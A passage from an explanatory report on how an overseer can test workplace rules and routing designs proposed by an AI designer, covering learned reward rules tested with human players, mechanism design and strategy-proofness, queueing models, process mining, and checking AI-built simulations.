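A majority can vote for a rule that is unfair to the minority, and in the unequal games three of the four players were poor. A survey after the vote gives some reason for concern, because by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would be better for them personally. Opinions about which rule was fairer, or better for the whole group, also predicted votes, but less strongly.

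The richer player had some protection because she could stop contributing and the others needed her money, so the rule that neglected her lost the vote. Many minorities lack this bargaining power. In the support centre, the night shift has 15 of the 1,000 workers. A scheme that moved bonuses from the night shift to everyone else could win by 985 votes to 15, and the majority might hardly notice if the night shift then did less.

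Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and mention adding protections to the training objective. Somebody would then have to decide whom to protect and how much, the sort of choice that training on votes was supposed to spare the researchers. A vote also leaves out people who are affected by a rule but don't take part in the vote. For example, support workers might vote for a rule that makes customers wait longer.

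Still, the votes of people who have tried both rules are better evidence of what they want than a researcher's guess. In this game, the popular rule also balanced total winnings and equality well, so there was no obvious conflict between choosing a popular rule and choosing a good one. Koster and colleagues offer their method as a way to find candidate rules and reject the idea of "AI government". They want human policy makers to decide whether a rule found this way is safe and fair enough to use.

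### A shared pool and a simpler rule

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a rule to maximize players' total winnings instead of their votes. Their trust game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule divides some of the pool among four players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200. If the players keep too much, the pool runs out and nobody receives anything more.

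In the first experiment, 160 groups played for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Equal shares usually led to collapse, and only 5% of those games reached the end with all four players still receiving money. A proportional rule paid players according to what they had returned in the previous round. More of these games lasted, but anyone who returned nothing was permanently excluded, and no game ended with all four players still receiving money. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players receiving money to the end in 30% of games.

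Under the learned rule, players won about 150% more than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three. Winnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 means everyone has the same) of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The learned rule was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

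The learned rule was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping all four players in the game. About 65% of games under the learned rule lasted to the end, and all four players were still taking part in just over half of those. That is about 36% of all its games, compared with 30% under the mixed rule.

The researchers found the network's behaviour hard to explain to players, so they wrote a simple rule with the same main features. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight of (R/200)²² on equal shares, where R is the amount in the pool. When the pool is full, at 200 units, everyone gets the same share. At 190 units that weight is about a third, and at 180 it is about a tenth, so the rule is almost entirely proportional unless the pool is nearly full.

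An earlier account of the same study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), reports that in the first comparison, new players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the network, and the money was shared more equally. The researchers then retrained the network on the new records and tested each rule with 80 groups. Players won somewhat more under the retrained network than under the simple rule, but their winnings were less equal.

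Players preferred the simple rule, even though the retrained network produced higher total winnings. They judged the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they would rather have played under it again. Some of this preference may come from the explanation they received, since in the first comparison the researchers had told players clearly how the simple rule worked. An overseer's choice between the two designs could therefore depend on whether they compared total winnings or asked the players.

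Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extended this approach to networks of overlapping pools. They also replaced the learned rule with simpler ones that did nearly as well. But their players were simulations that changed strategy according to a fixed formula, so we don't know how people would respond.

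### Rules written by language models

The systems described so far produce numbers, such as tax rates and shares of a fund. A language model can write a rule in words or code, which is closer to what the support centre's AI designer does. Several research teams tried this in 2025, but none of them tested the resulting rules with real people.

Two of the projects had language models write mechanisms and checked them by computation. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), the models wrote the rules as code and rediscovered Roger Myerson's auction design, which earns a seller the most revenue. The researchers left human feedback to future work. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) concerns rules for placing several facilities, such as libraries, based on where people say they want them. The researchers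 computed whether anyone could gain by lying about their preferred location, but did not test this with people.

In other projects, simulated participants responded to the rules. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model plans taxes, and the researchers evaluated its policies in a simulated economy. *LLM Economist* (2025) has a language model set taxes for workers who are also language models, each with an invented biography. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), one language model adds rules to the instructions of other models playing a game, or changes how many rounds of messages they can exchange.

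Luna, a language model that managed a shop, wrote rules for real employees there, but there was no similar shop under different rules to compare it with. The experiments with people tested rules that came from software other than language models.

### What a half-hour game can show about a workplace

Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom ran the DeepMind studies, still describe this research as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Even so, a short paid game can cheaply show that a rule fails as soon as people respond to it. The investment game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8, but it showed that richer players would stop contributing under a rule that neglected them. Researchers can also assign groups to rules at random, which a company can't do if it changes everyone's bonus on the same day. The support centre could ask a few dozen workers to play a game with a simplified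 version of the ticket bonus and see how quickly someone starts closing tickets early.

The company would learn much less if the bonus did well in such a game. Players in the DeepMind games could earn only coins, and the computer counted every one, so the games had no equivalent of the unmeasured effort in the multitask example. A rule that would make workers neglect difficult customers could still do well in a game that has no customers. The software also applied each rule exactly as written, whereas workers on a night shift can quietly ignore part of a scheme.

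The players were strangers in groups of four, with no way to agree on a plan. The fruit pickers worked beside their friends and slowed down together, which a game among strangers would probably not have shown. A game also could not reproduce the staff changes that helped to raise output at Safelite.

Another limit is that the experiments were short. In the longest of the shared-pool experiments, 80 groups played three games in a row. Winnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned rule and fell under the proportional one, so the learned rule's advantage did not wear off as players gained experience. But each game lasted only about 27 rounds, which may be too few to reveal longer-term effects like those in Haifa, where the parents were still collecting their children late four weeks after the fine had ended.

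## Checking incentives by analysis before anyone is affected

A short paid game can reveal only the tricks that its players think of in half an hour. For some rules, however, an analyst can prove before anyone works under them that no trick of a certain kind will benefit the person who tries it. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules, deals mostly with people who gain by misreporting what they want. A mechanism is incentive compatible if participants do best by reporting truthfully or acting as intended.

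### Three workers and three shifts

Suppose the support centre asks workers to rank shifts, and a program then assigns each worker a shift. There are three workers and three shifts, A, B and C, with one place on each shift. Workers 1 and 2 rank the shifts A, B, C, while worker 3 ranks them B, A, C. When several people want the same shift, the program follows that shift's priority order, which might reflect seniority or training. The order is 1, 2, 3 at A and 2, 3, 1 at B. C is everyone's last choice, so its order doesn't matter.

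The most obvious method is immediate acceptance, which makes first-choice assignments final before moving on to second choices. Workers 1 and 2 apply for A, and worker 1 gets it. Worker 3 gets B as its only applicant. Worker 2 then applies for B, but it is already filled, so she ends up with C even though she has priority over worker 3 at B. Worker 2 would have gotten B if she had falsely ranked it first.

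Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, keeps every assignment provisional until the end. Worker 1 again holds A and worker 3 holds B. But when worker 2 applies for B, the program compares her with worker 3 and gives her the place. Worker 3 then tries A, loses to worker 1 and takes C.

| Method and reports | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, all honest | A | C | B |
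| Immediate acceptance, worker 2 ranks B first | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | A | B | C |

A rule is strategy-proof if honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, gives the general theorem that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the workers when they are the ones who apply. This doesn't help worker 3, because somebody still has to work shift C. Under immediate acceptance, however, the good shifts go partly to people who know what their colleagues will ask for. Worker 2's lie helps her only because worker 1 wants A. If worker 1 had ranked B first, worker 2 would have missed out on her favourite shift by telling the same lie.

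Regret is the most that a participant could gain by misreporting:

regretᵢ = max over v′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)

Here vᵢ is what participant i really wants, v′ is anything she might report, v₋ᵢ is what the others report, and uᵢ is how much the result is worth to her. If worker 2 values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 1, her regret is 6 − 1 = 5 under immediate acceptance and zero under deferred acceptance. A strategy-proof rule has zero regret for every participant in every possible case.

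For three workers, a computer can check every case. Each worker has six possible rankings, so there are 216 combinations of honest preferences. In each combination, each worker can lie in five ways, which makes 3,240 checks in total. With 1,000 workers there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and only a proof can cover them all.

### Conditions that conflict

Rules that involve payments usually have to meet further conditions. Suppose one more person can take Friday off, and the day is worth £40 to Ana and £25 to Ben. The company asks for sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the day and pays the other person's bid. If both bid honestly, Ana wins and pays £25. Neither can gain by lying, because a person's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. The rule also satisfies individual rationality, meaning nobody ends up worse off by taking part.

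It fails budget balance, which requires the payments to add up to zero, because the company has collected £25 from its own staff. The company could give the £25 to Ben, but that would make the rule manipulable. Ben's bid would determine how much he receives, so he could get £14 more by bidding £39. An overseer should therefore ask which of these conditions an AI designer has proved, since a scheme that meets one may fail another.

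Some combinations of properties are impossible. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, cited in Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), shows that when there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, somebody can gain by lying in some situations unless one person dictates the result. A staff vote among three bonus schemes therefore can't be strategy-proof. The theorem doesn't apply to deferred acceptance because each worker is assumed to care only about her own shift.

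According to the revelation principle, any result a rule produces when people lie can also be produced by a rule under which honesty is best. Conitzer and Sandholm explain this by imagining an interface between the participants and the original rule. People tell the interface what they really want, and it submits whatever lie would serve them best. Under immediate acceptance, worker 2 would tell the interface A, B, C, and it would submit B, A, C for her. She would get B, as she would have by lying herself, but she would have no reason to lie to the interface. Designers can therefore limit their search to rules under which honesty is best.

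A weaker version of incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be best on average when everyone else is honest. It allows more rules, some with better results, but unlike strategy-proofness, it depends on participants having correct beliefs about one another.

### Having a computer find the rule

Economists used to devise mechanisms by hand and prove that they worked in a broad class of situations. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer finds a rule for one particular situation. The analyst lists the participants, the possible outcomes, the preferences each person might have and how likely those are. The computer then looks for the rule with the best average result, subject to a separate constraint for each possible lie, which ensures that nobody gains by telling it. Such a rule can succeed where no general rule could, because it only has to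 work for the listed preferences. It may not work for a worker whose preferences the analyst didn't list.

The two researchers proved that finding the best rule is NP-complete if the rule must choose a definite outcome without payments, even with only two participants, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. If the rule may use lotteries, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve. But Conitzer points out in *Open problem* (2026) that randomized rules would be unacceptable in many real applications.

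Even the easier version grows quickly. Take an auction with two bidders and three items, where each item has five possible values to each bidder. Each bidder then has 125 possible sets of values, which gives 15,625 combinations and almost four million conditions to ensure that neither bidder gains by lying. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) found that this program took 69 hours to solve.

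Their alternative, RegretNet, took about nine hours. It uses one neural network to decide who gets each item and another to decide what each bidder pays. The payment is a fraction of the bidder's stated value for what she receives, so an honest bidder never pays more than her items are worth to her. Training searches for each bidder's most profitable lie, then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and reduce the gain from that lie, which is called regret. The penalty for regret increases as training continues.

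The resulting auctions had an average regret below 0.001 in tests where items were typically worth between 0 and 1. They also closely matched the best known auctions in cases that economists had already solved. In one such case RegretNet earned 0.554, more than the 0.550 maximum for any strategy-proof auction. Dütting and colleagues attribute this to the regret being small but not zero. Some of the revenue therefore depends on bidders passing up a chance to gain by lying.

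### The difference between a proof and a failed search

Failing to find a profitable lie doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have been too weak. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) retests several neural auctions with a stronger search. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items.

| Auction | Regret by its original test | Regret by the stronger search |
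|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.005 | 0.366 |

RegretFormer had the highest revenue of the three, but that figure was calculated assuming honest bids, and bidders had a lot to gain by lying. RegretFormer's original test began each search from a single random lie, while RegretNet's began from 1,000. For ALGnet, the original estimate of what bidders could gain by lying was lower than the gain from lying about just one item, so the test had missed even simple lies. These estimates are also averages, so a few bidders could have a lot to gain even when the estimate is low.

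For simpler auctions, an actual proof is possible. In a single-item auction without lotteries, a rule can be strategy-proof only if a winner who raises her bid still wins. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) uses networks small enough for a program to check this condition exactly for every possible bid. When a network fails, the program produces a set of bids that breaks the condition, and the researchers use it in further training. If the network still fails, a repair step raises the price offered to the winner until the rule passes. In the main comparison, revenue was on average 0.26% below an upper limit that no auction can reach, compared with 2.7% for the best alternative. The exact check is practical only for very small networks.

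An overseer can also test a workplace scheme adversarially by searching for profitable deviations. Suppose the ticket bonus pays £1 per ticket. A typical fault takes ten minutes to solve, but a worker can close the ticket in two minutes with a useless reply. An honest worker then earns £6 an hour in bonuses, and a worker who sends only useless replies earns £30. Deviating gains the worker £24 an hour, so the scheme fails the test.

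Suppose the scheme also includes the rule borrowed from Safelite, under which reopened tickets go back unpaid to whoever closed them, and 60% of the customers who get a useless reply write in again. If the worker solves the fault properly the second time, each ticket takes her 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 minutes on average, and she earns £7.50 an hour, £1.50 more than an honest worker. If she instead sends another useless reply each time the customer returns, each ticket takes 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 minutes on average, and she earns £12 an hour. A search that considered only the first trick would have underestimated the gain by £4.50 an hour. Neither trick earns her more than honest work once at least 80% of these customers write in again, so the overseer knows to find out this percentage before she approves the scheme.

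The test's reliability depends on the list of actions and the effort put into the search, so the overseer should have someone other than the AI designer choose both. Language models can also play the participants, but they may miss the most profitable trick, just as people do.

### The redesign of the American medical match

New American doctors get their first hospital jobs through a clearinghouse, the National Resident Matching Program. Applicants and hospital programmes rank each other after interviews, and an algorithm assigns the jobs. Before the clearinghouse existed, hospitals competed by hiring earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they were appointing students two years before graduation. It ended this practice in the early 1950s. But in the mid-1990s many students suspected that the algorithm favoured hospitals, and in 1995 the clearinghouse's board hired the economist Alvin Roth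 to design a new one.

Theory suggested that the algorithm should produce a stable matching, in which no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to the matches they got. A pair who did would have a reason to make a private deal. Evidence from Britain supported this, where regional markets for new doctors had tried two stable algorithms, which both lasted, and six unstable ones, of which four failed. The regions differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth compared two of the algorithms in a laboratory. Six people played employers and six played workers, and matching early cost a player $1 or $2. Early matching fell after the experimenters introduced a stable algorithm, but not after they introduced an unstable one from Newcastle.

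The theorems about deferred acceptance assume that each applicant wants one job and chooses it alone. In the real match, about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants were in couples who wanted two jobs near each other. With couples, a stable matching may not exist, and ranking jobs truthfully may not be an applicant's best strategy. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes an algorithm designed to deal with this. It lets applicants apply as in deferred acceptance, then resolves, one at a time, the conflicts that couples cause. Roth and Peranson tested it on the rankings submitted in five earlier years.

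The algorithm found a stable matching every time. Switching which side applied would have changed the result for only about 20 applicants a year.

Roth and Peranson could not have tried every false ranking for every applicant. But in a market without couples, anyone who can gain by lying can do equally well by shortening her list, and preliminary tests suggested that this was nearly true of the real match. They therefore removed from each applicant's list the job she had received and every job below it, and ran the match again. They restored the lists of applicants who hadn't gained, and repeated the process until the group with shortened lists stopped shrinking. At most 11 to 22 applicants a year could have gained under the old algorithm, and 0 to 9 under the new one.

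Because they knew which lies to look for, they could estimate an upper limit on how many people could gain by lying. The searches on neural auctions could only set a lower limit on regret. The upper limit for programmes was slightly higher under the new algorithm, at 18 to 36 a year instead of 12 to 23. This fits another theorem, that no algorithm can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best policy for both sides.

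Roth and Peranson treated the submitted rankings as honest, but successful lying in earlier years could have made the opportunities look rarer than they were. So they also simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. The opportunities were again rare in large markets when each applicant ranked only a few programmes, as most real applicants do. When applicants ranked every programme and their preferences were unrelated, more than 90% of applicants in a market of 500 had more than one possible stable match. The reassuring results therefore apply to markets like this one, and a company with a different kind of assignment problem would have to run its own tests. The clearinghouse adopted the new algorithm in 1997 and first used it in 1998.

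### What can go wrong despite a proof

Strategy-proofness protects a rule against people who lie on their own, but not against people who lie together. Ana and Ben could agree that he will bid nothing for the Friday off. Ana would then get the day without paying and could give Ben £10, leaving both better off than if they had been honest. In early American auctions of radio licences, bidders used the last three digits of their bids to signal which licences they wanted. The regulator responded in 1997 by allowing only preset bid increments.

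People may also act in ways the analyst left out of the model. An Australian auction of satellite-television licences gave the licence to the next-highest bidder if the winner withdrew. As Roth recounts, one newcomer had submitted the highest bid, the next highest and several lower ones. It withdrew them one after another and bought two licences at a fraction of its original bids. An analysis that assumed one bid per company and no withdrawals would have missed this.

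Even a correct proof doesn't make people honest, because they may not know about it or believe it. In the 1990s medical students were discussing how to game the match, although almost none could have gained and most could only have hurt themselves. Roth and Peranson's method can't show how many did so. People may also have good reasons to hide what they want. Roth notes that even when an auction's rules make it safe for bidders to reveal the most they would pay, they may not do so if the information could be used against them outside the auction. A worker might not admit that she can tolerate working nights if she expects her manager to remember it.

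Finally, the rule may fail to meet a goal that nobody included. If the support centre runs deferred acceptance every month with the same preferences and priorities, worker 3 will get shift C every time. The company could give whoever worked C top priority the following month. But then somebody might request C in a quiet January to guarantee her first choice in February, so a rule that is strategy-proof within each month would not be strategy-proof over the year. A proof about shift requests is also no evidence that customers get good service, just as a bonus can raise measured effort while reducing unmeasured effort.

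### Which parts of a workplace design can be analysed

An analyst can check incentives only if the design states what people can report or do and what happens as a result, and if she knows what those people want. Many parts of a workflow meet these conditions, including shift and holiday assignments and queues in which departments rate the urgency of their own requests. Under the leaner routing in proposal (b), for example, workers might have to declare which products they can support. If the software sends harder tickets to workers who list more products, for no extra pay, an analyst can predict that workers will have a reason to understate their skills.

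Some pay schemes can also be checked this way. Suppose the support centre has £1,000 a month for workers who write help articles. Ana and Ben each write articles that answer 60 common questions, but 20 of the questions are the same, so together they cover 100. The company could pay each person for the questions that would go unanswered without their articles, which is 40 out of 100, or £400 each. Or it could use the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which people might join. Each would then be credited with 50 questions and get £500.

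*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) proved that paying people by the Shapley value, which may seem fairer and spends the whole budget, can produce situations where somebody always wants to join or drop out. Paying people for the value that would be lost without them always allows a stable outcome. If nobody's cost of taking part exceeds a tenth of the budget, any such outcome has at least 47% of the value that a manager who knew everyone's costs could achieve. The proof assumes that the company can value any collection of articles and that an extra article never makes the collection worse. If articles can contradict one another, many natural pay rules lose any such guarantee.

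The analysis becomes harder when a language model is part of the rule. For instance, the company might have a model grade each worker's account of how she solved a ticket, and pay her by the grade. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) studies payments for written advice and argues that nobody's report should influence the evaluation that determines their own pay. If a person's report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations by at most ε, and the evaluation can change the payment by at most L, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most 2Lε. With L at £10 and ε at 5%, that is £1. But testing the model from outside can't establish that ε is this small when people can write almost anything. The company would have to build the limit into the system, or base the pay on something the worker didn't write, such as a later audit.

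Reporting structures are the hardest to analyse in this way. An analyst can more easily check a rule about who approves refunds, or one that gives teams staff according to how many they say they need. Novikov (2026) writes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that standard mechanism design leaves out staff, structure and participants' beliefs, and that his own school, a Russian one that studies control in organizations, covers them. For proposal (c), the overseer could test whether workers would gain by sending difficult cases to a distant manager instead of solving them. She could not find out this way who would coach new workers once the team leaders had gone, unless someone had included coaching in the model.

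## Modelling the flow of work

The leaner routing in proposal (b) changes how tickets move between people, and the main risk is that tickets pile up somewhere. Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with running organizations efficiently, has a standard way to test such a change before anyone makes it. An analyst maps the current process, builds a model of it and checks the model against reality. She then uses the model to compare the current routing with the alternatives. Finally, she runs sensitivity tests, varying the numbers she is least sure of to see whether the same design still does best.

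### How the work is done now

A procedure manual is a poor source for a model of the workflow. *Extended Event Log* (2024) reports that organizations' existing process descriptions are often idealized and don't match what employees do. Process mining instead reconstructs the workflow from event logs, in which office software records each step, the case it belongs to and the time. The *Process Mining Manifesto*, by van der Aalst and colleagues, describes the subject of process mining as "real processes (i.e., not assumed processes)".

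Suppose that in the support centre's manual, the software assigns each ticket to a worker, who solves and closes it. A process-mining program can count how often each step directly follows another in last year's log, then draw the common paths. It might show that a fifth of tickets pass through a second worker, because the software sends billing questions to the wrong desk and the people there forward them by hand.

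Conformance checking compares the prescribed process with the process recorded in the log (*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, 2025). The differences may be waste or violations, but *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) points out that they can also be good practices the designers hadn't thought of. If an AI designer removed the step of forwarding billing questions as waste, those questions would stay with people who can't answer them.

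Event logs leave out whatever happens away from the software. If a worker asks a team leader for help, the log may show only a ten-minute gap, which looks the same as a coffee break. The overseer should therefore have someone watch the work and ask about the gaps before anyone models it.

### One desk and its queue

Suppose one desk can handle 10 tickets an hour and 8 arrive. The desk has time to spare, but tickets still wait, because they sometimes arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a ticket's arrival to its solution is

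W = 1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of tickets the desk can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. With these figures, W is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. Six of those minutes are work and 24 are waiting.

Under the AI's leaner design, the desk receives 9.5 tickets an hour. Its idle time falls from 20% to 5%, but the average time a ticket spends there, including waiting, rises to 2 hours. If the staff then slow down by 3%, to 9.7 tickets an hour, the average rises to 5 hours.

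| Tickets arriving per hour | Staff 3% faster | Normal speed | Staff 3% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 9 | 46 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2 hours | 5 hours |

The idle time let the desk catch up after a busy spell. A 3% slowdown makes customers wait five minutes longer if the desk has that idle time and three hours longer if it doesn't. Without the idle time, a 5% slowdown would make the queue grow without limit.

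The formula assumes that tickets arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody gives up waiting, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with most short and a few very long. If every ticket took exactly six minutes, the average would fall from 2 hours to about 1. The formula also assumes the desk has its own queue. If ten such desks shared one queue of 95 tickets an hour, the average would be only 16 minutes, but a 3% slowdown would still more than double it, to 34 minutes. The overseer should therefore ask whether the new routing combines queues or splits them.

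These are also long-run averages. Starting from an empty queue, the slower desk would take hundreds of working hours to get close to its 5-hour average, so the dashboard could look fine for weeks.

For anything more complicated, analysts use discrete-event simulation. The program keeps a list of coming events, such as the arrival of a ticket or the end of a shift. It jumps to the earliest one, updates the queues, schedules whatever follows and repeats. This lets the model include lunch breaks, several kinds of ticket and customers who write in again. To compare two routings, analysts give both the same arrivals and handling times, so that neither gets an easier workload by chance.

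### Staff who speed up and slow down

Much of the earlier research on hospital queues assumed that staff work at the same speed however busy they are. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested this assumption at a large American teaching hospital. They examined about 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients around the building. When the load on the porters rose by 20%, trips became about 3% faster. But after the share of busy porters had been ten percentage points above its expected level for four hours, trips took about 0.9% longer.

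The researchers also followed 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, who stayed for 13 days on average. When the unit was 10% fuller, patients left about 20%, or more than two days, sooner. This estimate adjusts for overwork, meaning above-normal load in the days before the patient arrived. Without that adjustment, the difference is less than 6%. After a week with occupancy one percentage point above normal, stays were about 2%, or six hours, longer.

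Overwork was also associated with more deaths. Of the patients studied, 6.8% died in hospital, and ten extra percentage points of overwork raised the risk by 2.2 points, to about 9%. High load at the time had no statistically significant effect on these deaths, but it led the unit to send patients home earlier, which was associated with a very small increase in deaths after discharge, fewer than one per 1,000 cases. Kc and Terwiesch allowed for age, illness and type of operation, but patients did not arrive in busy weeks at random, and the study covered only one hospital.

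A later study, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, also found that hospital staff can compensate for a high workload only up to a point. Beyond that, patients stay longer, so a manager who counts on staff speeding up may see work slow down instead. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals studied up to $138 million over 23 months.

Answering tickets is very different from surgery, so these percentages don't apply to the support centre. But at 9.5 tickets an hour, the forecast is 1 hour 15 minutes if the staff speed up by 3% and 5 hours if they slow down by 3%. The desk's ordinary records date from when it received 8 tickets an hour, so they can't show which will happen. The analyst could look for signs of both effects in the busiest weeks in the log and the weeks just after them.

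### Checking a model that an AI wrote

In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2012) divides the checking of a model into four parts: its assumptions, code, data and agreement with the real system. He recommends deciding how accurate the model must be before building it, and using an independent team when a mistake would be expensive. An independent team matters more if the AI designer wrote both the new routing and the model used to recommend it, because a single misunderstanding can then affect both.

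The overseer should ask for a plain-language list of the model's assumptions and have workers and team leaders review it. They may notice, for instance, that the model assumes customers will wait patiently for two hours, when real ones would telephone. If the model uses language models to stand in for staff, that assumption also needs checking.

Sargent suggests checking the code by following individual cases through the program and running it on simple or extreme inputs. The overseer can ask for a run with one desk and 8 tickets an hour, in which tickets should take 30 minutes on average. In a second run with 11 tickets an hour, the queue should keep growing.

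Such tests matter because a wrong simulation can look like a right one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) notes that simulation models often lack the built-in signs of correctness that optimization models have. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 build simulations for 18 manufacturing tasks. It produced a valid simulation in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes. Two attempts hit a limit on how much text the AI could process, and the other 13 produced simulations that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

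In one task, the instructions said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. Opus and a second AI model doubled the demand again in all nine of their attempts, and neither asked what the instructions meant. Checks on how the modelled processes behaved, such as whether an operator was busy while her machine was stopped, flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors in the main experiments. Comparison with a separately built reference model revealed all 30.

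A second model can also reveal people's mistakes. The researchers gave Opus the description of a welding workshop that experts had already simulated and published. The three models it wrote from scratch agreed with one another, but their results were about 6% slower than the experts'. The difference came from an error in the experts' model, which tied up the wrong crane. After the researchers corrected the error and the description, all nine new AI-built models came within 1% of the experts' result.

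Each of the first three models took about 14 minutes and cost about $2, so an overseer can afford a second one. But all nine attempts at the demand task made the same mistake, so she should get the second model from a different source and have a person check the description that both models start from.

**Data.** Sargent writes that data problems are often the reason attempts to validate a model fail. Handling times will be too long if the log counts a ticket as in progress through lunch, and too short if the analyst removed reopened tickets. The overseer should ask which months the data cover, what the AI removed, and why. The overseer should also request enough of the raw log for someone else to recalculate the averages.

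The usual way to test whether a model agrees with the real system is to hold back some of the records and see whether the model reproduces them. Sargent warns that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that it is usually impossible to have very high confidence in a model of a system nobody can observe. The second warning applies to a new routing, because nobody can observe it until someone adopts it.

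In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) had language models write simulators of loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster, then tested the simulators on what-if questions with known answers. Programs by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4% of the total, and 207 of these came from programs that had reproduced the recorded history exactly.

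Changes in routing caused 195 of the 277 errors. One question asked when a loan application would finish if the bank sent 30% of cases one way and 70% the other. Six programs answered 13 hours, the time in the records, when the correct answer was more than 57 hours. They ignored the new percentages, and the history test couldn't reveal this because the percentages had never varied in the records. Nearly all the errors that the history test missed came from one of the three methods for generating programs, and a plain coding agent made no errors, so such failures are avoidable.

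The researchers addressed this by testing for the effects that each kind of change should have. If the routing percentages change, for example, the right cases should switch paths and nothing that happened earlier should change. These tests left only 5 wrong answers, but they also rejected 7% of the correct ones. They did not help after a permanent change in the rules. When the researchers added one worker to a team, 47% of the programs' answers were wrong, and the tests rejected every answer, including the correct ones.

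The support centre's overseer could likewise ask to see which tickets move when the model's routing changes slightly. She could also use the model to predict the effect of a change the centre has already made, such as last year's new shift pattern, with only data from before the change.

A digital twin, a model that updates continually from live data, would keep up with changes in how people work. *Evaluating CFIR 2.0 in identifying digital twin implementation challenges in healthcare* (2025) describes the idea as very promising for hospitals. But live data also describe only the present routing, so a twin's forecast for a new routing would need the same tests.

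### Why few simulations lead to changes

Most of the evidence on what happens after a simulation comes from hospitals, and published papers seldom report that anyone carried out the recommendations. *A review on the relation between simulation and improvement in hospitals* (van Lent, VanBerkel and van Harten, 2012) found at least partial implementation in 16 of 89 papers, or 18%. It cites an earlier review of 342 papers on healthcare modelling that put the figure at 5.3%. The figure was 3 of 21 studies in *Patient flow within UK emergency departments* (2017) and none of 51 papers in *A systematic review of simulation methods applied to cancer care services* (2024), though one of the 51 described a successful pilot.

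The real rates are probably higher. Van Lent and colleagues wrote to the researchers and received replies about 41 of the papers. Of those projects, 18 had led to at least some change, and another 12 had never been meant to improve a particular hospital. Brailsford (2022) explains in *Closing the Implementation Gap* that journals reward new methods over useful results, that academics often publish before a hospital has had time to act, and that consultants rarely publish at all.

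Simulation also faces practical obstacles. Ten of the papers in van Lent and colleagues' review mentioned recommendations that improved one thing and made another worse, and four said that a simulation can't include culture or behaviour. Brailsford stresses that the people who will use a model should be involved at every stage of building it, since they tend to distrust one made elsewhere. *Implementation of simulation modelling to improve service planning* (2019) reports that specialist outpatient clinics adopted 80% of the recommended changes, and attributes much of this to leaders who involved staff and to a widespread feeling that something had to change. An AI designer can build a model overnight, but staff who weren't involved may have little reason to trust it.

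Overseers have little evidence of how often such forecasts come true. In one of the British emergency departments, a new way of treating patients with minor problems reduced breaches of the four-hour waiting target almost exactly as much as the model had predicted. But only 3 of the 89 papers in van Lent and colleagues' review gave any data on what happened after the change. In their survey, researchers described 14 models as at least partly correct in practice, although they had formally evaluated the results of only 7 projects.

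## Using simulated people as test subjects

A queueing model can show what happens if staff slow down by 3%, but it can't predict whether they will. To find out, an AI designer could describe the ticket bonus to a language model playing the support centre's workers and record how it responds. This is quick and cheap, and no real worker has to try out a bad scheme. How much the overseer can rely on the results depends on what she wants to learn.

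### Making a language model answer like a worker

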